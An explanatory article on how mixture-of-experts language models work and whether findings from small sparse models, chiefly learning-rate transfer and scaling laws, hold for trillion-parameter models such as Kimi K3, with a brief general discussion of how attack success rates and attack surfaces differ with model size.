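# Do findings from small mixture-of-experts models hold for very large ones? Evidence on capability and security

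## What a sparse model is, and what it means for a finding to transfer

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, also called a sparse model, is a neural network that passes each token (a word or fragment of a word) through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks. It leaves most of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, unused for any given token, whereas a dense model uses all of them. This design lets developers make a model much larger without making it much more expensive to run. The largest language models have trillions of parameters, and the largest that the public can download are MoE models.

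Most of what researchers know from controlled experiments on sparse models comes from small ones, because large ones are expensive to train. Mistral, a French AI company, trained its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 over roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, as Franzen reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). A controlled experiment would require repeating a run like that ten times with one setting changed each time, which hardly anyone can afford. So researchers change the setting on a model of a few billion parameters and hope the result holds at a few trillion. Sometimes it does, and the question is which results hold, both for what models can do and for how people can attack them.

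### Inside an MoE layer

Most language models are transformers: stacks of layers, each with two halves. The attention half brings in information from the other tokens in the text. The feed-forward half then processes each token separately. An MoE layer changes only the feed-forward half. Where a dense model has one big feed-forward network, the MoE layer has many smaller ones side by side, the experts, together with a small network called the router. (The word "expert" is a little grand. Nobody assigns the experts subjects; training settles which of them handles which tokens.)

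A token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, *x*. The router multiplies *x* by a small matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the *k* highest scores and drops the rest. It then rescales the remaining scores so that they add up to one, which gives each chosen expert *i* a weight, *g*ᵢ(*x*). Each chosen expert computes its own output, *E*ᵢ(*x*), and the layer adds these outputs together in proportion to their weights:

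*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*), where the sum runs over the chosen experts only.

The other experts do no work for this token, and that is where the saving comes from.

Suppose a layer has four experts and *k* is 2. For some token the router's scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the token goes to experts 1 and 3. Dividing their scores by their sum, 1.5, gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If expert 1 outputs (10, 0) and expert 3 outputs (5, 5), the layer's output is 0.6 × (10, 0) + 0.4 × (5, 5) = (8, 2).

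Raising expert 2's score to 0.59 leaves the output at (8, 2). At 0.61, expert 2 displaces expert 3, and if expert 2's output is (0, 10), the layer's output jumps to about (6, 4). In a dense layer, a small enough change in the input always makes only a small change in the output. This difference alone is a reason to expect that some findings about dense models fail for sparse ones at any size.

Real routers follow the same steps with variations. The largest model discussed here is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Kimi K3*, a summary by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis that draws on the model's published configuration file, K3's router converts each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, keeps the top 16 of 896 and rescales them. Each MoE layer also has two shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores. The experts that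 the router chooses among are called routed experts.

Suppose each of the toy layer's four experts holds one million parameters. The layer then has four million total parameters and two million active ones, which are those it uses for one token. Its sparsity, the number of routed experts divided by the number chosen, is 4 / 2 = 2. Granularity is how finely a layer's capacity is split up. If each expert is cut in half and the router chooses four of the resulting eight, total parameters, active parameters and sparsity stay the same, but the number of different sets the router can pick rises from 6 to 70. In Mixtral 8x7B, an early open sparse model from Mistral, each layer has 28 possible pairs of experts, and an experimenter could switch on every pair in turn. A layer of K3 has more than 10³³ possible sets of sixteen.

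Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, because an expert that receives more tokens gets more training, becomes more useful and so gets higher scores. Load balancing keeps the tokens spread fairly evenly, for instance by penalising uneven use during training or slightly raising the scores of underused experts. Expert parallelism means placing different experts on different processors, so that at every layer a token has to be sent to its experts and back. The trillion-parameter models need this because they do not fit on one processor. Uneven loads then slow the model down, since the whole group has to wait for the processor with the most work. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic.

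### How big the models are

The models in the table range from ones a university group can work with to the largest open ones. The figures for Mixtral, OLMoE (from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (from the Chinese company Alibaba) are those their developers published. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek) and Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, come from a comparison by Moonshot's Kimi Team in *Kimi K2* (2025). K3's figures come from its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

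| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 64 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 128 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 | 1 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 384 | 8 | 1 | 48 |
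| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 2 | 56 |

A model's sparsity and its ratio of total to active parameters can move in opposite directions. K3 is sparser than K2 because it uses a smaller share of its experts for each token, yet it uses a larger share of its parameters, 3.7% against 3.1%. The dimensions on K3's model card show why. Each routed expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. With 896 routed experts in each of 92 MoE layers, they hold about 2.72 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. The sixteen that a token uses in each layer total only about 49 billion parameters across all layers, less than half of the 104 billion active ones. Most of the other active parameters are in attention and the shared experts, which process every token.

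K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, still seems to be the largest open-weight model, meaning the largest whose developer has published its parameters for download. When Moonshot released the weights in July 2026, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka called it by far the biggest in his *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026). Until then, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro had led China's industry with 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to AAP's *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*. The same report mentioned that MiniMax, another Chinese company, was developing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, slightly fewer than K3. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same size as K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. Its weights were public by 5 November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). No announcement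 of a larger open model had surfaced by early December 2026. Closed models may well be larger, but the companies behind the strongest ones do not publish their sizes.

### The different ways to be larger

The scale of a sparse model includes at least five quantities, and these do not all grow together from one model to another. From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2, total parameters rose by 54% and routed experts by 50%, while active parameters fell by 13%, so K2 takes more storage but less computation per token. Mistral Large 4 has about the same total as K2 but uses 49 billion active parameters for each token, about 50% more than K2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more computation spent on post-training (the later stage that shapes how a model behaves), so it has grown only in training.

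Larger models are not always trained on more data, either. The Kimi Team trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained the far smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 36 trillion. The gap is wider for individual experts, because a routed expert learns only from the tokens sent to it. If the load is even, each expert in K2 receives one token in 48, or about 320 billion during pre-training. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B is much smaller but receives one token in 16, or more than 2 trillion, about seven times as many. Anyone who wants to apply findings about how experts specialise in the Alibaba model to K2 has to account for this difference, which is separate from the difference in model size.

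Some effects depend on sparsity and hardly at all on size. Imagine a perfectly fair router that hands out tokens at random, and a batch of 4,096 tokens. In a Mixtral layer each expert receives 1,024 of them on average, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about 3%. In a K3 layer each expert receives 73, and chance moves that by about 12%. A tiny model with 896 tiny experts would have exactly the same problem as K3. A trillion-parameter model with eight enormous experts would not. So a balancing method that works well on eight experts has not been put to the test that matters, even if the eight experts are huge. (Moonshot itself writes that at K3's sparsity routing becomes a first-order challenge.)

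The number of processors is another separate factor. A fault in how a server moves tokens between processors can appear even in a small model if it is spread over sixty-four of them, but not in a model that runs on only one.

K2 and K3 both pass a list of 7,168 numbers from one layer to the next, so they are equally wide in that respect, but K3 is deeper, with 93 layers to K2's 61. This matters for settings such as the learning rate, because the theory treats added width and added depth differently.

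A clean comparison would change one of these things and keep the others fixed, which developers of very large models almost never do. The closest example may be K3, which Raschka considers essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot had released the year before. That is a 58-fold increase in size with, by his account, one new architectural component. It is decent evidence that the design works at both sizes, but it shows little about any single ingredient. Moonshot puts K3's overall gain in scaling efficiency over K2 at about 2.5 times, but credits the architecture, training recipe and data jointly, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the extra sparsity.

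### Three strengths of transfer

The claim that a finding "transfers" from small models to large ones can mean that a number stays the same (transfer of a value), that an ordering stays the same (transfer of a ranking), or only that the same effect exists at both sizes (transfer of a mechanism).

An experiment by the Kimi Team shows the difference between a value and a ranking. To decide how many experts K2 should have, the team trained a series of small models with eight chosen experts and one shared expert, varying only the number of routed experts. More experts gave a lower loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) for the same amount of computation. A sparsity of 48 reached a validation loss of 1.5 with 1.69 times less computation than a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than a sparsity of 16, and 1.15 times less than a sparsity of 32.

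The value transfers if a trillion-parameter model at sparsity 48 also saves a factor of 1.69 over one at sparsity 8. The ranking transfers if 48 still beats 32, 32 still beats 16 and 16 still beats 8, by any margin. The Kimi Team needed only the ranking to choose a sparsity of 48 for K2, because 48 is better than 8 at full size whether the saving is 1.69 or 1.2. They did not train a second K2 at sparsity 8 to check the ranking, and the expense would have been hard to justify. Developers normally act on a ranking from small runs and get a good large model without ever testing the ranking directly at that size.

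Small runs could not settle the choice on their own. The team stopped at 48, although the loss was still falling as they added experts, because more experts make the infrastructure more complex. How much that complexity matters depends on the hardware, so another company could accept the whole loss curve and still choose a different number.

One example of a mechanism is the growth of attention scores during training with Muon, the procedure the Kimi Team used to update parameters. Some of these scores can grow until training becomes unstable. In a model with 53 billion total parameters, the largest scores soon passed 1,000. In K2, which is about twenty times the size, they rose quickly to the limit of 100 that the team had imposed. The comparison shows only that the mechanism was present in both models, because it is unknown how high K2's scores would have gone without the limit.

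Security findings have the same three levels. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the unwanted output, under a stated judge and test set. Suppose an attack works 40% of the time on a small model. The 40% figure is the least likely to transfer, since a stricter judge would change it even if the model stayed the same. The finding that one defence beats another is somewhat more likely to transfer, and the finding that the attack works at all is more likely still. That last finding may be enough for someone deciding what to worry about, but a developer who wants to tell customers that a model withstands 99% of attacks has to measure the rate on that model.

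Negative results need extra caution. An attack may fail on a small model because the model lacks the ability that the attack exploits, and a large model may have that ability.

### The attack surface

A security finding also concerns a particular part of a system's attack surface, which is the set of all points at which someone can make the system misbehave: its prompts, its training data, its weights and the machinery that serves it to users. A model's size affects each of these differently. Sending a prompt to K3 is as easy as sending one to OLMoE, but altering K3's weights is harder. Anyone may download either model, and a hobbyist can retrain OLMoE on modest hardware, but few people have 64 accelerators to spare for K3. Well-funded attackers do have them, and a developer cannot recall weights once they are published. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity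 leaders and government authorities before it published the weights of Large 4.

Few people can run a trillion-parameter model themselves, so most of its users reach it through a provider's servers, where tokens from many users can pass through the same experts at the same time. A researcher who runs OLMoE alone on one graphics card has no other users' tokens in the batch, and so can't detect a weakness that depends on them.

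## Theory: when settings tuned on a small model remain right for a large one

Before training starts, developers have to choose the hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high makes training unstable. The Kimi Team could choose K2's sparsity from a ranking of small models, but for the learning rate, developers need the specific value that suits the large model. With hyperparameter transfer, they tune the rate on a small model and use the result to calculate the rate for the large one, so they don't have to try several rates at full size.

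### Why the best learning rate moves with size

A neuron in a layer of width *N* multiplies each of its *N* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. At the start of training the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the typical size of the sum grows only as √*N*. Starting weights with a typical size of 1/√*N* therefore keep the sum about the same size at every width.

Training updates add up instead of cancelling. Adam, for years the standard update procedure for language models, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, in whichever direction lowers the loss. All *N* changes push the neuron's output the same way, moving it by about η × *N* (if the inputs are around 1 in size). With η = 0.001, one step moves the output by about 0.26 in a layer of width 256, and by about 7.2 in a layer of width 7,168, the width of K2 and K3. To make the wide layer learn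 at the same pace, a developer has to divide the rate by 28.

The maximal-update parameterization, or muP, applies this reasoning to every matrix in the network. Matrices inside the network get starting weights of about 1/√*N* and a learning rate proportional to 1/*N*. The embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, keeps the same rate at every width, because widening the network adds no terms to its sums. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used muP to tune one base rate on a narrow network and apply it to a wide one. They did not expect settings that mainly prevent overfitting to carry over, because the right strength for these depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Their theory covers only width, and they relied on experiments for dimensions such as depth and batch size.

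Even for width, the theory describes what happens in the limit. Under muP, a network's behaviour converges as its width goes to infinity, and the best learning rate should converge too, but this may require very large widths. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) gives an example with two-layer networks on an artificial task, in which the setting that suited widths up to 8,192 was clearly not the best one for wider networks. This is a toy problem, but it shows that a flat trend across small models may not continue in larger ones.

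Tuned settings transfer less reliably across depth than across width. In *u-μP*, a refinement of muP for dense models, Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024) found that the best learning rate stayed constant across width, drifted a little with training length and batch size, and drifted more with depth. They recommend small test models that differ from the target mainly in width. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) compares two rules for adding layers under a combination of Muon and AdamW (a common variant of Adam), and reports that one kept the best base learning rate roughly in place and the other did not. The effect of depth matters for a step like the one from K2 to K3, which added layers but no width.

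### Three ways to grow a sparse model

A sparse model can also gain experts, choose more of them per token, or make each one wider. Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, analysed three combinations:

- **Fixed experts:** the layer and its experts get wider, but the number of experts stays the same.
- **More experts of fixed width:** the layer gets wider and gains experts, and each expert keeps its width.
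- **Everything together:** the layer, the experts' width and the number of experts all grow in proportion.

Whenever the number of experts grows, the number chosen per token grows with it, so sparsity stays constant throughout.

For each combination they derived the one version of muP that meets its formal conditions. Roughly, these require that no layer's output vanishes or explodes as the model grows, and that training changes each output by an amount that does not depend on model size. This version worked when the number of experts was fixed. Wider models performed better, and the same learning rate suited them all. It was unreliable when the number of experts grew, because the best learning rate changed and larger models often performed worse than smaller ones.

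The trouble arises when the layer averages its experts' outputs. If a hundred experts each shift the output by 1 in the same direction, the average shift is 1. If the directions are unrelated, the shifts mostly cancel and the average is about 0.1. In general, averaging over *M* experts preserves the size of contributions that point in the same direction and shrinks unrelated ones as 1/√*M*.

Each expert in an MoE layer applies two matrices in sequence. When training changes the second matrix, all experts receive the same error signal from the layers above, so their changes reinforce one another and keep their full size. The experts' random starting weights are unrelated, so their contributions partly cancel, and the part of the output that comes from them shrinks as 1/√*M*. The effect of any change in the layer's input shrinks at the same rate, because it reaches the output through those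 same random weights.

Changes to an expert's first matrix depend on the expert's width. A wide expert passes the shared error signal back almost undistorted, so the changes remain similar across experts. A narrow expert passes back only a few random directions of the signal, and these differ between experts, so the changes cancel. The imbalance is therefore worst when a model grows by adding many experts of fixed width, and Vankadara and colleagues say modern designs increasingly grow this way.

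All this can happen without breaking muP's formal conditions, which require only that the total change in a layer's output reach the right size at some point early in training. One part of that change can shrink away while the total meets this requirement.

The corrected rules, which Vankadara and colleagues call the maximally scale-stable parameterization, require every part to keep its size. For experts of fixed width, the rules multiply the variance of the second matrix's starting weights by *M*. This makes the weights √*M* times larger and cancels the 1/√*M*, but each expert's output before averaging also grows as √*M*, which could strain numerical precision when *M* is very large. When the experts get wider too, this remedy makes the error signal explode, so all experts instead start with identical weights and produce the same outputs at first. They then diverge because the router sends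 them different tokens. With fixed experts, the only change is to start the router at zero, which made little difference.

To rule out bad tuning as the reason muP failed, Vankadara and colleagues trained small networks with a single MoE layer to classify images from 100 categories, for 1,000 steps each. At width 128, they tried every combination of at least five values for each of six settings, which took at least 15,625 runs for each set of rules and each way of growing the network. They then used the best settings on larger networks. Under muP, the best learning rate often rose with size until it reached the highest stable value, while accuracy fell. Under the corrected rules, the best learning rate stayed the same and accuracy rose.

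Such a search would take too much compute on language models, so the experiments on them tested only the main predictions, using models of up to 2.5 billion parameters trained on 2.5 billion tokens. The corrected rules again gave a stable learning rate and steady improvement.

This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence about how much it harms a large language model. The finding that muP models get worse as they grow comes from the image networks, where the imbalance partly corrected itself during training. A large run lasts far longer than 1,000 steps, so the model may have time to recover. The theory is most rigorous for plain gradient descent. The rules for Adam rest on heuristic arguments, and the analysis does not cover Muon, the optimizer used to train K2.

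### Studies in which the learning rate did transfer

Three other groups report that the learning rate transfers in MoE models, and all three used versions of muP without any such correction.

Małaśnicki, Ciebiera and colleagues (2025), in *μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts*, varied the width of models with eight experts, one chosen per token. The experts widened along with the layer. The best learning rate stayed nearly constant, with a slight upward drift that they also saw in dense models. Tuning at width 128 took less than 1/250 of the compute of a full run at width 2,048. Vankadara and colleagues also found that muP works when models grow with a fixed number of experts.

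Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, started from a small model with eight layers and four experts, then varied width, depth, the number of experts and the size of each expert. The models ranged from 51 million to 2 billion total parameters, and each trained on about 1 billion tokens. The best learning rate and the best scale for the starting weights both transferred.

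The findings of Jiang and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Vankadara and colleagues on what happens when everything grows together. Jiang and colleagues used almost the same muP rules that Vankadara and colleagues found unreliable in that case, but their main sweeps changed one dimension at a time. Their width test is again growth with fixed experts. Their expert-count test adds experts to a layer of constant width, which is outside the three combinations that Vankadara and colleagues studied. For joint growth, Jiang and colleagues argue mathematically that a stable limit exists, while Vankadara and colleagues found in experiments that muP was unreliable on the way to it. Both can be right, since a limit can exist even if some contributions vanish as the model approaches it. The joint experiments are the more relevant evidence for anyone scaling several dimensions at once.

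Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, from the South Korean company Kakao, came closest to what developers of large models do. They increased width and the total number of experts together but kept the number of experts chosen per token fixed, so sparsity rose eightfold from the smallest model to the largest. Training with Muon, they found that the same learning rate was best for models of 0.6, 2.2, 8 and 30.7 billion total parameters when they used muP's adjustment, but that the best rate shifted without it.

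This does not contradict Vankadara and colleagues either. When each token uses the same number of experts at every model size, the average has the same number of terms too, so the cancellation should not get worse as models grow. But the test was coarse. Kim and colleagues tried nine learning rates, with neighbouring ones differing by factors of between 1.3 and 3, so they could have missed a modest shift.

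| Study | What grew | Sparsity | Tokens per run | Did the best learning rate stay put? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Małaśnicki and colleagues | Width, and expert width with it | 8 | 1 to 5.2 billion | Nearly |
| Jiang and colleagues | Width, depth, expert count and expert size, one at a time | 4 or 12 | 1 billion | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Width and expert count together | Rose eightfold | 1.3 billion | Yes |
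| Vankadara and colleagues, language models | Width and expert count together, with or without expert width | Constant | 2.5 billion | Yes, under the corrected rules |

A poor learning rate can also distort findings about other design choices. Vankadara and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons of many narrow experts with a few wide ones used poor scaling rules and should be revisited. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison at small scale with transferred settings and found that, at a fixed number of parameters, more and smaller experts still performed better.

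### Training length

muP relates models of different sizes that train for the same length of time. It gives no rule for a longer run, and the best learning rate does change with length.

Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, measured the effects of width and training length separately on MoE models with eight experts, two of them chosen per token. A base rate of 0.02 was at or near the best for widths of 128, 256 and 512, each trained for 5,000 steps. At a fixed width of 256, with runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps, the best rate fell roughly as the cube root of the training length, so a run eight times as long needs about half the rate.

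Most of the sweeps in the table used between 1 and 3 billion tokens, while K2 trained on 15.5 trillion. If the cube-root rule held over that range, the best learning rate for a 1-billion-token run would be about 25 times too high for a run of K2's length. Apte checked the rule over only a fourfold range, so the figure of 25 is a rough guide at best. Still, it shows that a developer who adjusted the learning rate perfectly for width would also need to adjust it for training length.

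The ranking of two learning rates can fail to transfer from a short run to longer ones even when all the models are small. In *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (October 2026), a tuning run on 0.5 billion tokens favoured one learning rate over half that rate by 0.003 in loss. In the longer runs, the half rate won with every random seed, by 0.008 to 0.012. The lower rate also reduced the effect described in the title by about three quarters, as measured in the first MoE layer. A researcher who had used only the tuned rate would have reported an effect about four times as large as at the better rate.

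Kim and colleagues measured how the best learning rate changes with training length. They trained a model with 10.8 billion total parameters on about 500 billion tokens at several learning rates, estimated the best rate at regular intervals, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line predicts a best rate of 0.000385 for 10 trillion tokens. It fits the data well (an *R*² of 0.95), but the data run only from 255 to 502 billion tokens, and 10 trillion is about twenty times the upper end of that range. The good fit is therefore only weak evidence that the line stays straight that far out.

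### Sparsity

Jiang and colleagues kept sparsity fixed because they did not expect the learning rate to transfer between sparsity levels. Attention and the router process every token in a batch, while a routed expert processes only its share. In a batch of 500,000 tokens with an even load, each expert receives 125,000 tokens at a sparsity of 4 but only about 9,000 at K3's sparsity of 56. At the higher sparsity, each expert's updates are much noisier but the attention matrices' updates are not, and the same base learning rate has to suit both. Their experiments partly confirmed that the best settings change with sparsity.

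Other results suggest that the change is small, at least over a modest range. When Małaśnicki and colleagues added experts and still chose one per token, the best rate fell slightly, by about as much as it had risen with width. Kim and colleagues raised width and sparsity together and found no change in the best rate. Two small drifts may have cancelled out, but their design can't settle this because, as they acknowledge, it doesn't separate the effect of sparsity from that of width. Vankadara and colleagues list as a limitation that their analysis does not cover rising sparsity.

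Transfer failed more clearly when Małaśnicki and colleagues changed the granularity. Splitting the experts more finely shifted the best learning rate, and their version of muP had no correction for this. A developer who tunes on a model with a few wide experts and then trains one with hundreds of narrow experts therefore needs rules that account for granularity, even if the two models have the same sparsity.

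### What generalisation theory adds

Generalisation theory asks how well a model will do on data it has not trained on. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derived an upper bound for MoE models. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the expected error is at most

approximation error + *N*ₐ / *n* + *L* ℓ *k* log(e*M*/*k*) / *n*,

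where *n* is the number of training examples, *N*ₐ the number of active parameters, *L* the number of layers, ℓ the length of the text in tokens, *M* the number of experts and *k* the number chosen. The approximation error is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The last term reflects the number of different routes that tokens could take through the experts.

That term is small compared with the number of active parameters. For K3, *k* log(e*M*/*k*) is about 80, compared with about 5 for Mixtral. Multiplied by 92 layers and a text of 8,192 tokens, it comes to about 60 million, while K3 has 104 billion active parameters. Taken at face value, the bound implies that a developer can add experts with almost no penalty, and that results about dense models also apply to mixture-of-experts models if one counts active parameters instead of total ones.

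There is reason to doubt this bound. A simple example is a layer that has a thousand experts and chooses one per token, where each expert only outputs a constant for its own group of inputs. Training has to find a thousand constants, which requires examples from all thousand groups, but the bound counts only one constant plus the logarithm of a thousand. This is because the proof counts the parameters along one fixed route. That count is right for a single input, but other inputs go to other experts, whose parameters also have to be learned. Zoubeirou a Mayaki describes the bound as a conservative worst case, but it looks too optimistic for this example. The bound also does not involve the training procedure, so it gives no guidance on learning rates.

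### The largest size at which anyone has checked

Among these studies, the largest sparse model with a full learning-rate sweep is Kakao's, which has 30.7 billion total parameters and was trained on 1.3 billion tokens. K3 has about 90 times as many parameters, and K2 was trained on about 12,000 times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues also compared models of 5.6 and 20.7 billion parameters over 100 billion tokens, testing fewer learning rates, and the best rates for the two models agreed closely at every training length they examined. This is probably the best evidence so far that transfer across width holds in longer runs.

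Developers have used transferred settings on much larger models. Kim and colleagues trained a model of 155 billion total parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using the learning rate their line had predicted. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan tuned the settings for LongCat-Flash, which has 560 billion total parameters, on a test model of width 768 and scaled them up with a related set of width rules. It then trained LongCat-Flash on about 20 trillion tokens.

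Neither run included a sweep at full size. Kim and colleagues point to competitive benchmark scores and a loss curve without spikes, and they say that checking whether the rate was optimal would have been too expensive. Their evidence shows that the rate was usable. But in the October study of Muon, doubling the better rate raised the loss by only about 0.01, and a developer with a single large run and nothing to compare it with would not notice an increase that small.

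## Controlled training series: predicting the loss of large sparse models

A developer with only one large training run can compare that run's loss with a prediction. Researchers make such predictions by training a series of increasingly large models with the same recipe and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to their losses. A 2022 scaling law for MoE models implied that the advantage of having experts fades as models grow. Later laws, also fitted to small models, implied the opposite.

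### How a scaling law is fitted

Suppose no model can get its loss below 1.4, because text is partly unpredictable. A model with 1 billion parameters reaches 2.2 and one with 10 billion reaches 2.0. Their excess losses, measured above 1.4, are 0.8 and 0.6, so a tenfold increase in size multiplied the excess by 0.75. If that continues, a model with 100 billion parameters will have an excess of 0.45 and a loss of 1.85. This relationship is a power law, and plotting the excess against model size gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

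The amount of data matters too. For dense models, most researchers start from the form that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law:

*L* = *c* + *a* / *N*^α + *b* / *D*^β

Here *L* is the final loss, *N* the number of parameters (no longer the width of a layer), *D* the number of training tokens and *c* the floor. The second term is the loss due to limited size and the third is the loss due to limited data. Researchers train models of many sizes for many lengths of time, then use a computer to search for the values of *a*, *b*, *c*, α and β that bring the predictions closest to the measured losses. A careful team leaves some runs, preferably the largest, out of the fit and uses them to check it, because the law will be used to predict the loss of even larger models.

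A scaling law for MoE models needs additional variables, such as the number of experts and their granularity, and each one adds coefficients. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to fit five coefficients. One of the main MoE laws has eleven coefficients but was fitted to about 280 runs.

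### The 2022 prediction

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind. They varied the base size from 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters and the number of experts up to 512, and tried three ways of routing each token to one expert. Every model, whatever its size, trained on 130 billion tokens. Their law was

log *L* = *a* log *N* + *b* log *Ê* + *c* log *N* log *Ê* + *d*

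where *N* is the number of active parameters, and *Ê* is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off when there are very few or very many. The coefficient *a* describes the gain from size, *b* the gain from experts, and *c* how much one reduces the other; *d* is a constant. With the best routing method, doubling the number of experts cut the loss by about 2.4% in the smallest models but only 1.3% in the largest.

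The formula implies that this decline leads to a cutoff, a model size beyond which more experts would bring no improvement. The benefit of more experts depends on *b* + *c* log *N*. For the best method, *b* was −0.108 and *c* was 0.009, so the sum reaches zero when log₁₀ *N* is 12, or one trillion active parameters. Using unrounded coefficients, Clark and colleagues put the cutoff at 937 billion for this method, and at 85 and 83 billion for the other two. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, is past two of the three cutoffs.

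The team warned strongly that these cutoffs applied only to training on 130 billion tokens, would probably rise with more, and could shift by orders of magnitude with a small error in a coefficient. If *c* were 0.010 instead of 0.009, the one-trillion cutoff would fall to 63 billion. An appendix also contained a clue to what was wrong. When the team trained its smallest models for four times as long, the loss fell by 0.05 without experts and by 0.07 with 512 of them, so the sparse models gained more from the extra data.

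### The missing variable

Training on 130 billion tokens gives a model with 15 million parameters about 8,700 tokens per parameter. A model with 1.3 billion parameters gets 100, and one with 937 billion would get about one token for every seven parameters. So the larger models in the series were also trained less thoroughly. If experts need a lot of data to be useful, their advantage will shrink as the models in such a series get larger, even if size itself does not reduce it.

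Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied training length separately, from 16 to 130 billion tokens, in over 100 runs with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They also varied granularity, *G*, which they defined as the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. Their law was

*L* = *c* + (*g* / *G*^γ + *a*) / *N*^α + *b* / *D*^β

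with *N* now the total number of parameters. The new coefficients *g* and γ describe how much finer experts help. With the fitted values, going from *G* = 1 to *G* = 16 reduces the size term by about 8%.

The exponent on the data term was 0.147 for MoE models and 0.127 for dense ones, so sparse models gain more from longer training. When size, training length and granularity are chosen to suit the compute budget, the law predicts that an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ arithmetic operations will match a dense model trained with 20 times as many. The predicted advantage grows with scale, to a factor of more than 40 above 10²⁵ operations.

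Krajewski and colleagues attributed the 2022 result to its fixed training length and fixed expert size. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Ant Group, reached a similar conclusion in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They found that, for any given compute budget, the best MoE model uses less computation per token than the best dense model and trains on more tokens. Training both on the same dataset therefore leaves the MoE model undertrained.

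A third law makes it possible to check this diagnosis, because it covers dense and sparse models with one formula and includes data. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, proposed

*L* = *a* *Ê*^δ *N*^(α + γ ln *Ê*) + *b* *Ê*^ω *D*^(β + ζ ln *Ê*) + *c*

where *N* is again active parameters and *Ê* the adjusted number of experts. The coefficients δ and ω let the number of experts change the size of each term, while γ and ζ let it change how quickly each term falls. For any fixed number of experts, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla form. With the published coefficients, it gives

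- dense: *L* = 1.364 + 30.36 / *N*^0.1817 + 53.98 / *D*^0.1965
- 32 experts, one chosen: *L* = 1.364 + 16.54 / *N*^0.1557 + 234.7 / *D*^0.2652

The table compares the 2022 and 2025 laws' predictions of how many times larger a dense model would have to be to match a model with 32 experts, if both models were trained on 130 billion tokens.

| Active parameters of the sparse model | 2022 law (best routing method) | 2025 joint law |
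|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 100 billion | 1.4 | 4.5 |

Both laws predict that the advantage of sparse models shrinks over the range that Clark and colleagues measured, though at different rates. Beyond that range, the 2022 formula predicts a continued decline because it has no term for data. In the joint law, a very large dense model is short of data, so making it larger hardly helps, while the sparse model gets more out of the same tokens.

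So the fixed training length was a problem because it kept the amount of training data out of the formula, and the advantage might not have vanished even at 130 billion tokens. However, the last two rows are extrapolations for both laws, so neither the 4.5 nor the 1.4 is a measurement. The two series also used different data and architectures.

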